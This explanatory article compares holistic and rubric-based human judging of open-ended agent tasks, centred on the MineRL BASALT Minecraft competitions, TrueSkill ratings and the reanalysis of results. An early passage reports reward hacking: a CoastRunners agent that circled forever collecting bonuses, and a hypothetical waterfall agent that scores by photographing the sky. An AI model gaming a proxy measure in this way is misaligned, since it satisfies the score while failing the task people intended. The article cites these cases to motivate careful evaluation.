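# Rubric-based and holistic human judgments of open-ended agent tasks

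## What are the two ways of asking people to judge an agent?

An AI agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment, such as a video game or a web browser, to carry out a task. For many tasks, a much simpler program can check the result, such as whether a chess agent won or whether a player's inventory contains a diamond. Open-ended tasks are described only in words, and nobody knows how to write a program that decides how well an agent did them. To compare agents on these tasks, researchers usually record the agents at work and ask people to judge the recordings. They can ask each person for one overall verdict or for answers to a list of narrower questions, and the two methods may favour different agents.

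The MineRL BASALT competition, which ran in 2021 and 2022, set tasks of this kind in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and place blocks in a large generated landscape. One of its four tasks was to make a waterfall. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2022 instructions. The agent starts in the mountains with a water bucket, some cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel. It has five minutes to "build a beautiful waterfall", move to a good viewpoint and take a scenic picture. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent presses the Escape key, which ends the attempt, and whatever is on the screen then counts as the picture. One complete attempt, by an agent or a person, is called an episode.

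A program could check part of this task. The game's data show whether the player emptied the bucket, but not whether the waterfall is beautiful or the picture scenic. For those, a programmer would need a stand-in, such as the height of the fall or the share of blue pixels in the last frame. But an agent trained on a stand-in learns to score well on it, which may not require doing the task well. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle forever collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Similarly, a waterfall agent trained on blue pixels could score well by photographing the sky. Shah and colleagues argue that any measure other than human judgment would probably need some formal specification of the task, which is missing here.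 People therefore have to judge the results, and there is no better measure to check their judgments against.

A holistic judgment is a single overall verdict on an episode, or on which of two episodes is better. A criterion-based judgment consists of separate answers to several narrower questions about the same episode. The written list of criteria, with any rules for scoring them, is a rubric. The BASALT judges of 2022 watched two recordings side by side and gave both kinds of judgment, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a public dataset of their answers, print the form. The overall question, the one that asks for the holistic judgment, was "Which player is better overall?" The narrower questions about the waterfall, slightly shortened, were these:

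- Did this player create a waterfall?
- Was the player looking at it when the video ended?
- Which player moved more efficiently?
- Which chose the better location?
- Which took the better picture?
- Which seemed more human-like?

Suppose the left player pours water over a low bank and takes a dull but correct picture of the trickle. The right player makes a tall waterfall from a cliff but ends the episode facing the wrong way, so it has no picture. The right player is better on location but worse on the picture. A judge who compares the players on each criterion can report both results without deciding how much the missing picture matters, whereas a judge who is asked which player did better overall has to weigh it against the better location.

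### One episode or a pair

Some of the questions in that list concern one player and others concern two. A direct question is about one episode taken alone, such as whether the player created a waterfall. A comparative question is about which of two episodes is better in some respect. This choice is independent of the choice between a verdict and criteria, so there are four combinations:

| | One episode alone | Two episodes compared |
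|---|---|---|
| **Holistic** | How well did this player do the task, from 1 to 5? | Which player is better overall? |
| **Criterion-based** | Did this player create a waterfall? | Which player took the better picture? |

The BASALT form had questions in three of the four cells. It did not include an overall mark for a single episode, so the wording in that cell is invented.

In *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), a test of AI systems that build whole video games, ten people each examined 20 pairs of games, with both games in a pair made from the same prompt. They first rated each game on five criteria, such as its core mechanics and the depth of its content, using five-level scales. Then they gave an overall verdict on the pair, choosing game A, game B or neither. In *IDAT* (2024), people played a collaborative building game in Minecraft with each of two agents and then said which agent was better.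 This was a holistic comparison without a rubric, though participants also left comments.

Milani and colleagues justify comparing episodes, rather than marking each one separately, by pointing to agents that complete only part of a task, as most BASALT agents did. If an agent builds a waterfall but takes no picture of it, it is hard to say what mark it should get with nothing to compare it to. One judge may give it a 2 and another a 3 even if they think equally well of it. Judges who compare two episodes only need to agree on which is better, so they don't need to share a scale.

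However, a comparison doesn't show how well either agent did. Two agents that stand still for five minutes draw, and so do two that make equally good waterfalls. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) recovered a little of this information in *MCU*, a collection of 3,452 small Minecraft tasks. Their 20 expert players could answer that A was better, that B was better, that the two tied, or that both were bad. The same experts also rated single episodes.

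### From comparisons to ratings

A pile of answers saying "left" or "right" is not yet a ranking. Counting each agent's share of wins would be unfair, since some agents will have met stronger opponents than others. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. It gives each agent $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

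$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

If agent A has strength 3 and agent B has strength 1, A wins with probability 3/4, or 75%.

In practice, researchers know who won and look for the strengths that make those results most probable. If A beat B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B beat C in 20 of 30, the best-fitting strengths for A, B and C are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. The model's estimate of A's chance of beating C is then 6/7, or about 86%, even though no judge compared the two.

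That last step works only if one number per agent is enough to predict every match. But if judges prefer A to B for its picture, B to C for its location and C to A for its speed, no set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences.

The same formula can describe a judge's choice between two single episodes. Shah and colleagues suggested this to BASALT entrants who wanted to test their training methods without paying anyone. The idea was to take a Minecraft task that does have a numerical reward $R$, and to simulate a person choosing between episodes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with

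$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}.$$

Here $e^{\beta R}$ is the strength, and $\beta$ controls how reliable the simulated judge is. The judge picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and nearly always picks the episode with more reward when $\beta$ is high.

BASALT based its actual rankings on TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each agent's skill from wins, losses and draws. Microsoft researchers designed it to match players of similar ability in online games. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) represents each player's skill as a bell curve whose mean is the best guess and whose width is the uncertainty. A player's performance in any one match varies randomly around that skill. A player wins by outperforming the opponent by more than a set margin, and a smaller gap produces a draw. A draw therefore counts as evidence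 that two agents are close in skill, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry formula does not account for draws. This matters for BASALT because judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of the 2022 comparisons, depending on the task.

After each match, TrueSkill revises both bell curves by Bayes' rule and uses the revised curves as the starting point for the next match. On the scale that Microsoft's Xbox Live used, every new player starts at a mean of 25 with an uncertainty of about 8.3. If one new agent beats another, and one match in ten between equals ends in a draw, the winner's mean rises to about 29.4, the loser's falls to about 20.6, and both uncertainties shrink to about 7.2. The means change more after a surprising result than an expected one, and more for an agent that has played few matches than for one that has played many. The uncertainties also help organisers decide which pair of videos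 to show next, since matches with unpredictable results provide the most information.

The starting value of 25 is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every agent's rating would not change any prediction, and neither would doubling every Bradley-Terry strength. A rating is therefore meaningful only relative to the ratings of the other agents in the comparison.

BASALT rescaled its ratings within each task, subtracting the average over the agents in the comparison and dividing by their spread (or by 1, if the spread was smaller than that), so each score is relative to the agents in that comparison. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a waterfall score of 2.81 for KAIROS, the team that won in 2021. The better of the two human experts in the 2022 competition scored 2.42 on the same task. These scores don't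 show that KAIROS outperformed the expert, because KAIROS was scored relative to the 2021 entries, which included no human players, and the expert was scored relative to a different field a year later.

### What a score is supposed to measure

A score's construct is the quality it is meant to measure. For the waterfall task, this is presumably competence at making a waterfall and photographing it well, though people could reasonably disagree about whether the construct also includes moving efficiently or seeming human.

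Reliability is how much repeated judgments of the same episodes agree. It is high if the same player usually wins when a second judge watches the same two waterfall recordings, or when the first judge watches them again a month later.

Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct, the quality it is meant to capture. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge who always picks the picture with the taller waterfall is consistent, but will pick it even when the picture is ugly.

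*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges that borrows from measurement theory, ties reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error, such as a judge's lapse of attention, lowers reliability, while systematic error, such as a shared preference for height, lowers validity. Hiring more judges averages out the lapses of attention, but if all of them favour height, it only measures that preference more precisely.

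A score can also be less valid because it covers too little. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcome measures that capture only part of the performance. A rubric that covered only whether the player created a waterfall would have this problem, because the picture is half of the task.

### The case for each

The main argument for a holistic verdict is that it can account for things the rubric's writers didn't foresee. For example, an agent might make a good waterfall and take a good picture of it, but tear up half the mountainside in the process. The waterfall rubric has no question about damage to the landscape, so the agent loses nothing on the criteria, but a judge who answers the overall question can still count the damage against it. The judge can also weigh the criteria differently in each episode. A perfect location matters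 somewhat if the agent made a waterfall and hardly at all if it didn't, and writing a rubric that covers every such dependence is tedious.

If judges give only overall verdicts, an agent's builders can't see why it got a low rating. Shah and colleagues planned the extra questions in BASALT partly so that the answers could explain the score. They conceded that the explanation would be incomplete, because judges may also respond to features that nobody asked about.

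Criteria are better at showing where an agent fails. Milani and colleagues found from the separate answers that GoUp, the 2022 winner, created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to that of the human players but did much worse on location and on the picture. Its builders could tell from this which part of the agent to work on. Criteria also make disagreements between judges easier to trace. If two judges agree on who took the better picture and who chose the better spot but name different winners, they probably weigh the two differently, or one of them is counting something that isn't on the list.

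This assumes that judges answer each question independently. A judge who already likes the left player's waterfall may also credit that player with efficient movement that the video doesn't show. Psychologists call this the halo effect. When it is strong, six answers may hold little more information than one.

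## What did the BASALT judges see and answer?

The waterfall task is one of four in BASALT. In each, the player works in a generated Minecraft landscape until it presses Escape or runs out of time. Milani and colleagues reprint the instructions that entrants read in 2022 for all four tasks.

In FindCave, the player starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a natural cave without digging down from the surface. In CreateVillageAnimalPen (AnimalPen for short), the player starts at a village with fences, gates and animal feed, and has five minutes to build a pen beside one of the houses and get at least two animals of the same kind into it. The pen needs a gate and may not hold a second kind of animal. The player must also leave the village unharmed, which rules out taking animals from existing pens or attacking villagers. BuildVillageHouse has a twelve-minute limit. The player must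 build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and again without harming anything, then give a short tour by turning slowly until all the walls and the roof have come into view.

### One question in 2021

The 2021 judges answered one question about each pair of recordings: which agent completed the task better? While the competition was open, visitors to its website and entrants made the comparisons, and each comparison earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, explains on its *Problem Statements* page that paid contractors made the comparisons for the final ranking. Entrants could not judge at that stage, so they could not sabotage their rivals.

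Shah and colleagues thank eight people for these final comparisons, which ran into the thousands. The resulting order was completely different from the one on the public leaderboard, which rested on too few comparisons to be reliable. In the competition proposal, Shah and colleagues had planned to ask about specific features of each performance as well, but their later account of the contractors' work mentions only the one question. As far as that account goes, the 2021 scores are holistic judgments made without a rubric. (A separate round of comparisons, on human-likeness, decided a side prize.)

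### What a judge did in 2022

A year later the organisers changed both the judges and the form. They also graded entries themselves during the competition. Under AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules*, they watched a recording of one episode and gave the agent a holistic mark from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no better than random actions, 2 meant as good as the organisers' example agent, and 5 meant human level. These marks gave entrants a rough idea of where they stood and did not count towards the final ranking.

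The final ranking came from outside judges, whom the organisers recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Milani and colleagues describe the procedure and print screenshots of the form. Each job went like this:

1. The website picked one of the four tasks at random.
2. It picked two agents whose match would do the most to reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill ratings, and showed a recording of each. Both recordings came from the same world seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a landscape, so both players had started in the same spot.
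3. The judge read the task description and watched the two recordings, which the form called the left player and the right player. Example videos of good attempts, with reasons why they were good, were available on request.
4. The judge answered the direct questions by marking the left player, the right player or both.
5. The judge answered the comparative questions with "left", "right", "draw" or "N/A".
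6. The judge answered the overall question with "left", "right" or "draw".
7. The judge justified that last answer in at least 100 characters.

The shared seed matters most in FindCave, because a player that happens to start beside a cave mouth needs little skill to find it. The organisers used a fixed list of seeds for each task, which also lets later researchers run new agents in the same worlds.

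### The questions

The specific questions differed by task. Here they are, slightly shortened:

| Task | Direct questions, about each player | Comparative questions: which player ... |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Did it find and enter a cave? | found a cave fastest? moved more quickly and efficiently? was better at searching unexplored areas? was better at going where caves are likely? was better at noticing possible caves in view? was better at realising that it had found one? seemed more human-like? |
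| MakeWaterfall | Did it create a waterfall? Did it end the video looking at a waterfall it had made? | moved more efficiently? chose the better location? took the better picture? seemed more human-like? |
| AnimalPen | Did it harm the village? Did it build a pen that animals could not escape from? Did the pen hold at least two animals of the same type? Did it hold only one type? Did it have a gate? Was it next to a house? | chose the better location? searched more effectively for animals? penned them more effectively? seemed more human-like? |
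| BuildVillageHouse | Did it harm the village? | chose the better location? built the structure most like a house? was better at avoiding or removing unnecessary blocks? was better at using the appropriate blocks? matched the village's style better? built the better-looking house? seemed more human-like? |

This gives eight specific questions for FindCave, six for MakeWaterfall, ten for AnimalPen and eight for BuildVillageHouse. The judges made 722, 682, 914 and 731 comparisons on these tasks. With the overall question added to each form, the number of answers is

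$$9 \times 722 + 7 \times 682 + 11 \times 914 + 9 \times 731 = 27{,}905,$$

which is exactly the total that Milani and colleagues report. The total therefore counts every question on every form, including the ones that a judge answered with "draw" or "N/A".

The lists cover some tasks much better than others. AnimalPen's direct questions follow the instructions almost clause by clause. For the house task, the only direct question was whether the player harmed the village, and a player that stood still for twelve minutes would pass it. Judges had no direct question about whether the player built a house, and no question of any kind about the tour. The FindCave form didn't mention digging, so a judge who saw a player tunnel into a cave, against the rules, could only count it in the overall verdict.

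A few of the questions also can't be answered from a recording alone. A player that walks past a cave may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and kept going for some other reason, so a judge has to guess when answering the question about noticing.

The waterfall form described the 2021 method of taking the picture, which was to throw a snowball. According to the instructions in the retrospective, the 2022 players pressed Escape instead. A judge who waited for a snowball might have concluded that neither player took a picture, and judges were instructed to answer "draw" in that case. This was probably rare, since one of the direct questions pointed judges to the end of the video, but it would have made the answers about the picture less informative.

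### A verdict with a rubric in view

TrueSkill computed the ranking from the answers to the overall question alone, counting each as a win, a loss or a draw. In principle, an agent could have been judged better on every criterion in a comparison and still have lost it.

However, the overall question came after the specific ones, at the bottom of the same page. The instructions said the specific questions "may help you decide" who did better. The organisers gave no weights and no rule for turning the answers into a verdict, so judges could use the list, add to it or ignore it. The 2022 ranking is therefore based on holistic judgments, but the judges made them just after working through a rubric.

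The written justifications suggest that at least some judges relied on the list of criteria. Milani and colleagues print one randomly chosen justification per task. In the one for the house task, the judge preferred the player on the right for managing to build a house, but added that "he failed to use the appropriate type of block", which is close to the wording of an earlier question on the form. We can't tell from one example how common this was, but it illustrates why the 2022 data can't show what the same judges would have decided without seeing the criteria.

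### Who judged, and at what cost

Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs on Mechanical Turk and an acceptance rate of at least 99%. They also had to pass a multiple-choice quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player. To pass, they had to correctly tick or leave blank at least 65% of the boxes. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the quiz excluded people who had never played but didn't select experts. The instructions also asked for at least five hours of experience with the game.

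The organisers then read the justifications and threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for reasons such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues found the compulsory justification very useful for this filtering and recommend it to other competitions. They also consider the pool of workers diverse, because even the most active worker supplied only 10% of the answers. But around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, so together they account for at least a third of the data.

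The organisers paid workers $3.75 per comparison, expecting each one to take 15 minutes. Workers took about five minutes on average, so they earned almost $44 an hour. The total cost was $14,849, which is just under $5 per valid comparison and about $870 for each of the 17 agents in the final data. The 2021 proposal had budgeted around $100 per submission.

The extra criteria seem to have added little to judging time. AnimalPen and MakeWaterfall have the same five-minute limit, and the AnimalPen form has four more questions, but judges spent only 24 seconds longer on AnimalPen (320 seconds against 296). This is weak evidence because the tasks differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that judges spend most of their time watching.

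Judges spent an average of 375 seconds on a house comparison, including the time to answer the questions and write a justification. Each comparison involved two recordings of up to 720 seconds each. Unless most of the agents ended their episodes early, many judges must have sped up the videos or skipped parts. This would have little effect on judging whether the finished house looks good, but more on judging whether a player damaged something along the way.

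### Draws

Judges called many of the matches a draw:

| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| AnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues take the higher rates for the pen and the house to mean that the agents were harder to tell apart on those tasks, and they collected more answers there to make the ratings more stable. The house still had the fewest decisive answers, 411, compared with 521 for FindCave.

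In 2021 the draw rate had been 80%. The new form may have contributed to the fall, since specific questions could help judges spot differences, but several other things changed too. Milani and colleagues point out that the agents had improved. The 2022 entrants could build on VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from videos, so nearly all of their agents could at least walk around and explore. Milani and colleagues also mention the switch from a small pool of contractors to Mechanical Turk. The 2022 field also included two human experts and an agent that pressed keys at random, all easy to tell from a typical entry. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so we can learn very little about the effect of a rubric from the two draw rates.

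### From verdicts to a leaderboard

TrueSkill gave each agent one rating per task. Before combining the four tasks, the organisers applied the rescaling mentioned in the previous section, which in symbols is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}.$$

Here $x$ is the mean of an agent's TrueSkill rating, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of those means over all agents on that task. Without the rescaling, a task with widely spread ratings would dominate the total.

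The maximum in the denominator is unusual. It keeps the divisor at 1 or more, so chance differences in ratings stay small when every agent fails a task in much the same way. In that case $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it would make the chance differences count as much as real differences on another task.

The 2021 results show how much this can matter. Shah and colleagues used the same formula that year, when no team made much progress on the house. Their published scores imply that the house ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, while the uncertainty of each rating was typically around 0.7. The differences between the teams were therefore almost certainly noise, and dividing by 0.09 would have made them eleven times larger. If the organisers had divided by the actual standard deviation on every task, KAIROS, the winner, would have come fourth.

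For 2022, the main rows of the leaderboard look like this:

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
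| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

Milani and colleagues list seven more teams, with averages between −0.15 and −0.38. In the text, they give GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the team's four task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73, so 2.09 looks like an error.

GoUp came first among the teams on every task except FindCave, where UniTeam did better. GoUp combined image recognition with hand-written scripts. To build the house, for example, its agent ran fixed sequences of actions that put up pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched a collection of human recordings for the situation most similar to its own and copied what the person did next. The organisers' baseline was a version of VPT that they had trained further to imitate human recordings of each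 task. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the baseline's trouble with waterfalls, pens and houses to its short memory, since the agent acts on a brief stretch of recent video, which is too little to carry out a long plan.

The human experts, two of the researchers behind the dataset, were far ahead of everyone else. The organisers had offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* defines human-level performance as judges preferring the agent's episodes to human ones at least half the time. This was also a holistic comparison, so an agent could have reached human level with houses unlike anything a person would build, provided judges liked them as much.

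### What the criteria added

The specific answers did not affect the leaderboard, but the organisers published them with it. Milani and colleagues analysed them for six players: the two experts, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. On every criterion, the experts did at least as well as the learning agents. As expected, the random agent scored poorly on almost every criterion, except that it did little harm to the villages.

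The results for GoUp are the most informative. It made waterfalls at close to the human rate but did badly on location and on the picture. Part of this contrast may come from the form of the questions. Judges were asked directly whether each player created a waterfall, which gives a success rate, but they compared players on location and picture, so those results depend on the opponents, and two of the five here were experts. But GoUp also did poorly on the other direct question, whether it ended the video looking at its waterfall, and that result doesn't depend on the opponent.

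In FindCave, GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at heading for places where caves are likely, but it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that the part that recognises caves was the bottleneck. GoUp's builders could not have learned this from the overall score of 0.31, because an agent that recognises caves perfectly but wanders aimlessly might get the same score.

These findings rest on fairly little data. The analysis covers only 394 of the 3,049 comparisons, those between two of the six players. Each player appears an average of about 33 times in each of the four tasks, which is enough to notice a large weakness but not to separate two similar agents.

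Milani and colleagues also ran the justifications through software that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. Comparisons that involved a human expert drew more positive comments than the rest. Among the four agents, no differences were statistically significant, even between GoUp and the random agent. The tone of the comments was therefore a much less sensitive measure than the verdicts or the criteria.

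### Newer agents on the same tasks

The judges worked between November 2022 and January 2023, and AI agents have changed a lot since then. Milani and colleagues released the answers, recordings and judging website so that others could add new agents without paying to compare all the old ones again. They recommend using the same seeds, human judges and TrueSkill.

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, followed this only in part. Their agent, Mirror, has two components. One generates a short video of what should happen next in the game, and the other works out which keys and mouse movements would make it happen. They tested Mirror and several of the 2022 entries on the 2022 seeds, but replaced the comparisons with pass-or-fail criteria, which they considered fairer because they are objective. In FindCave, an agent passes if it enters a cave or a ravine.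 In MakeWaterfall, it passes if it places the water and has the waterfall in view in the last frame. The success rates were as follows:

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, trained with recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained without them | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
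| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each task has eleven seeds, and every agent's rate in the table is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests one episode per seed. If so, the gap between 36% and 45% in the waterfall task is a single episode. The gap between Mirror and the older agents in FindCave is larger, and Mirror comes close to the human rate there.

Some of these results fit the 2022 verdicts. UniTeam beats GoUp at finding caves on both measures. Ryu and colleagues observed that GoUp sometimes places water and then freezes once it is underwater. This could explain why the 2022 judges so often saw GoUp make a waterfall but not end the video in front of it.

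The two measures differ most on the house task. GoUp's success rate is 91%, close to the human 100%, but the 2022 judges rated it more than a point below both experts. All passing houses get the same credit, but a judge comparing two of them can prefer the one that suits the village. The waterfall criteria also leave out beauty, although it is part of the instructions. Mirror without recorded actions and GoUp both pass on 36% of waterfalls, and we can learn whose waterfalls people prefer only by showing them waterfalls from both agents.

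## Does a different question change the ranking?

The 2022 leaderboard ranks agents by their results on one question, which player was better overall. The organisers could have used another question from the form, such as which player seemed more human-like. The most direct evidence on whether this changes the order comes from *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022), by KAIROS, the team that won in 2021. The team compared its winning agent with three other kinds of player and asked judges three questions about each pair.

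### Three questions about the same recordings

These were the four kinds of player:

- Behaviour cloning: an agent that learned only by imitating recordings of human players.
- Hybrid: the winning agent, which followed a hand-written plan for each task. It used a trained image classifier to recognise things like caves and mountain tops, and had learned from human recordings how to move around.
- Engineered: the same agent with random movements in place of the learned navigation.
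- Human: recordings of people that the competition had supplied as training material. Not all of these people completed the task.

There were ten recordings of each kind of player on each of the four BASALT tasks. A website picked a task and two recordings at random. The judge then answered which agent best completed the task, which was the fastest to complete it and which behaved more like a human. The possible answers were "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and "None". Seven judges filled in 268 forms. Goecks and colleagues calculated separate TrueSkill ratings for each question and task, counting "None" as a draw. Averaged over the four tasks, the ratings and their uncertainties (one standard deviation) were:

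| Question | Behaviour cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20.3 ± 1.8 | 24.2 ± 1.5 | 25.5 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 1.9 |
| Fastest | 19.4 ± 1.9 | 26.9 ± 1.5 | 27.6 ± 1.4 | 28.4 ± 1.7 |
| More human-like | 20.1 ± 2.0 | 26.0 ± 1.6 | 26.9 ± 1.6 | 36.4 ± 2.1 |

The order is the same on all three questions, but the gaps differ widely. Humans lead the hybrid agent by 7.1 points on "best", 0.8 on "fastest" and 9.5 on "more human-like". With TrueSkill's default settings and ignoring draws, humans would therefore win about 88%, 55% and 95% of matches.

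The uncertainties in this table are averages of the uncertainties on the four tasks. This makes them about twice as large as they should be, because errors in four separate ratings partly cancel out in the average. Even with the correct figures, the humans' lead on speed is smaller than its uncertainty, so we can't tell from these data whether humans or the hybrid agent were faster overall. The hybrid agent's lead over the engineered agent is also too small to be sure of on any of the questions.

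Goecks and colleagues also report differences as percentages, such as a 53.2% higher speed rating for the hybrid agent than for the humans on the waterfall task. Such percentages mean little because TrueSkill's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 25 points to every rating would reduce this difference to 23%.

### The order within each task

The separate ratings for each task vary more:

| Task | Question | Behaviour cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
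|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Best | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| | Fastest | 24.7 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 32.8 |
| | More human-like | 21.5 | 26.6 | 28.3 | 39.0 |
| MakeWaterfall | Best | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| | Fastest | 14.7 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 18.9 |
| | More human-like | 21.3 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| AnimalPen | Best | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| | Fastest | 18.6 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
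| | More human-like | 21.5 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 40.6 |
| BuildVillageHouse | Best | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| | Fastest | 19.8 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 33.2 |
| | More human-like | 16.0 | 27.4 | 24.6 | 39.6 |

On the waterfall task, humans are a close second on "best" but ten points behind both the hybrid and the engineered agent on speed. Goecks and colleagues explain that people took longer to find a good spot and to signal that they had finished. The instructions ask for a beautiful waterfall, so looking for a good spot is part of doing the task well, but it counts against a player on speed. This task is the main reason the humans' average lead on speed is so small. On the other three tasks, they lead the hybrid agent by an average of 4.4 points.

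The humans did not also win on "best". Goecks and colleagues point out that the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described. By contrast, the two experts in the 2022 competition made much better waterfalls than any agent.

In FindCave, players get almost the same ratings for "best" and "fastest", differing by at most 0.4 points, presumably because doing this task well mostly means finding a cave quickly. However, behaviour cloning ties with the engineered agent on "best" but is five points behind it on human-likeness.

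One possible reason is that both agents often failed. When judges compared the two directly and were asked which performed best, they answered "None" 44% of the time. But judges can still say which of two failed attempts looks more human, so asking about human-likeness can separate agents that tie on completion. It's still odd that behaviour cloning, which is trained to imitate people, seemed less human than an agent that moves at random. Goecks and colleagues attribute its low human-likeness to the lack of a hand-written routine for getting out of water, which both of the other agents had.

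In AnimalPen, humans are far ahead on "best" and human-likeness, but the hybrid agent is slightly ahead on speed. It built its pen by replaying a sequence of actions from a human recording, so it didn't have to pause to choose where each fence post should go. Only the house task has the same ranking on all three questions.

### Which reversals exceed their uncertainty?

Some of these changes in order could be due to chance. A simple check is to divide the difference between two ratings by its uncertainty:

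$$z = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}.$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two ratings, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are their uncertainties. For example, the hybrid agent leads the humans by 2.14 points on "best" in the waterfall task. The uncertainties are 1.39 and 1.62, so

$$z = \frac{2.14}{\sqrt{1.39^2 + 1.62^2}} \approx 1.0.$$

If TrueSkill's uncertainties are right, this leaves about a 16% chance that the humans were actually better. A ratio of 2, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, would leave about a 2% chance.

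The four kinds of player form six pairs on each task, or 24 in total. The order changes with the question in four of these pairs, shown in the first four rows below. The last row compares the hybrid agent with the humans on the waterfall task, where the order stays the same but the gap grows a lot. Each cell gives the leader, the size of the lead and, in brackets, the ratio $z$.

| Task and pair | Best | Fastest | More human-like |
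|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall: engineered and human | Human by 1.2 (0.5) | Engineered by 10.1 (3.8) | Human by 2.0 (0.9) |
| Waterfall: engineered and hybrid | Hybrid by 3.4 (1.6) | Engineered by 0.1 (0.0) | Hybrid by 2.4 (1.2) |
| AnimalPen: hybrid and human | Human by 7.4 (3.3) | Hybrid by 1.3 (0.6) | Human by 12.6 (4.3) |
| FindCave: behaviour cloning and engineered | Cloning by 0.03 (0.0) | Cloning by 0.5 (0.3) | Engineered by 5.1 (2.3) |
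| Waterfall: hybrid and human | Hybrid by 2.1 (1.0) | Hybrid by 10.0 (4.0) | Hybrid by 0.4 (0.2) |

In each of the four reversals, at least one of the two leads is uncertain. For example, the engineered agent was almost certainly faster than the humans at making waterfalls, but the humans' lead on "best" is only half as large as its uncertainty, so the engineered agent could be ahead on both questions.

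However, there is good evidence that the question changes the size of the gaps. To test this, we can divide the change in a gap by the combined uncertainty of the four ratings involved. On the waterfall task, the gap between the humans and the engineered agent changes by 11.3 points when the question is "fastest" rather than "best", which is 3.2 times the uncertainty. The ratio is 2.8 for humans and the hybrid agent in AnimalPen, and 2.4 for the same pair on the waterfall task. For behaviour cloning and the engineered agent in FindCave, the ratio is only 1.8 when the question is human-likeness rather than "best".

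The same check weakens some of the study's other comparisons. Goecks and colleagues report that the hybrid agent outperformed humans on four of the twelve combinations of task and question, but only its lead in waterfall speed has a ratio above 2. The hybrid and engineered agents, which differ only in how they navigate, are not clearly separated on any of the twelve.

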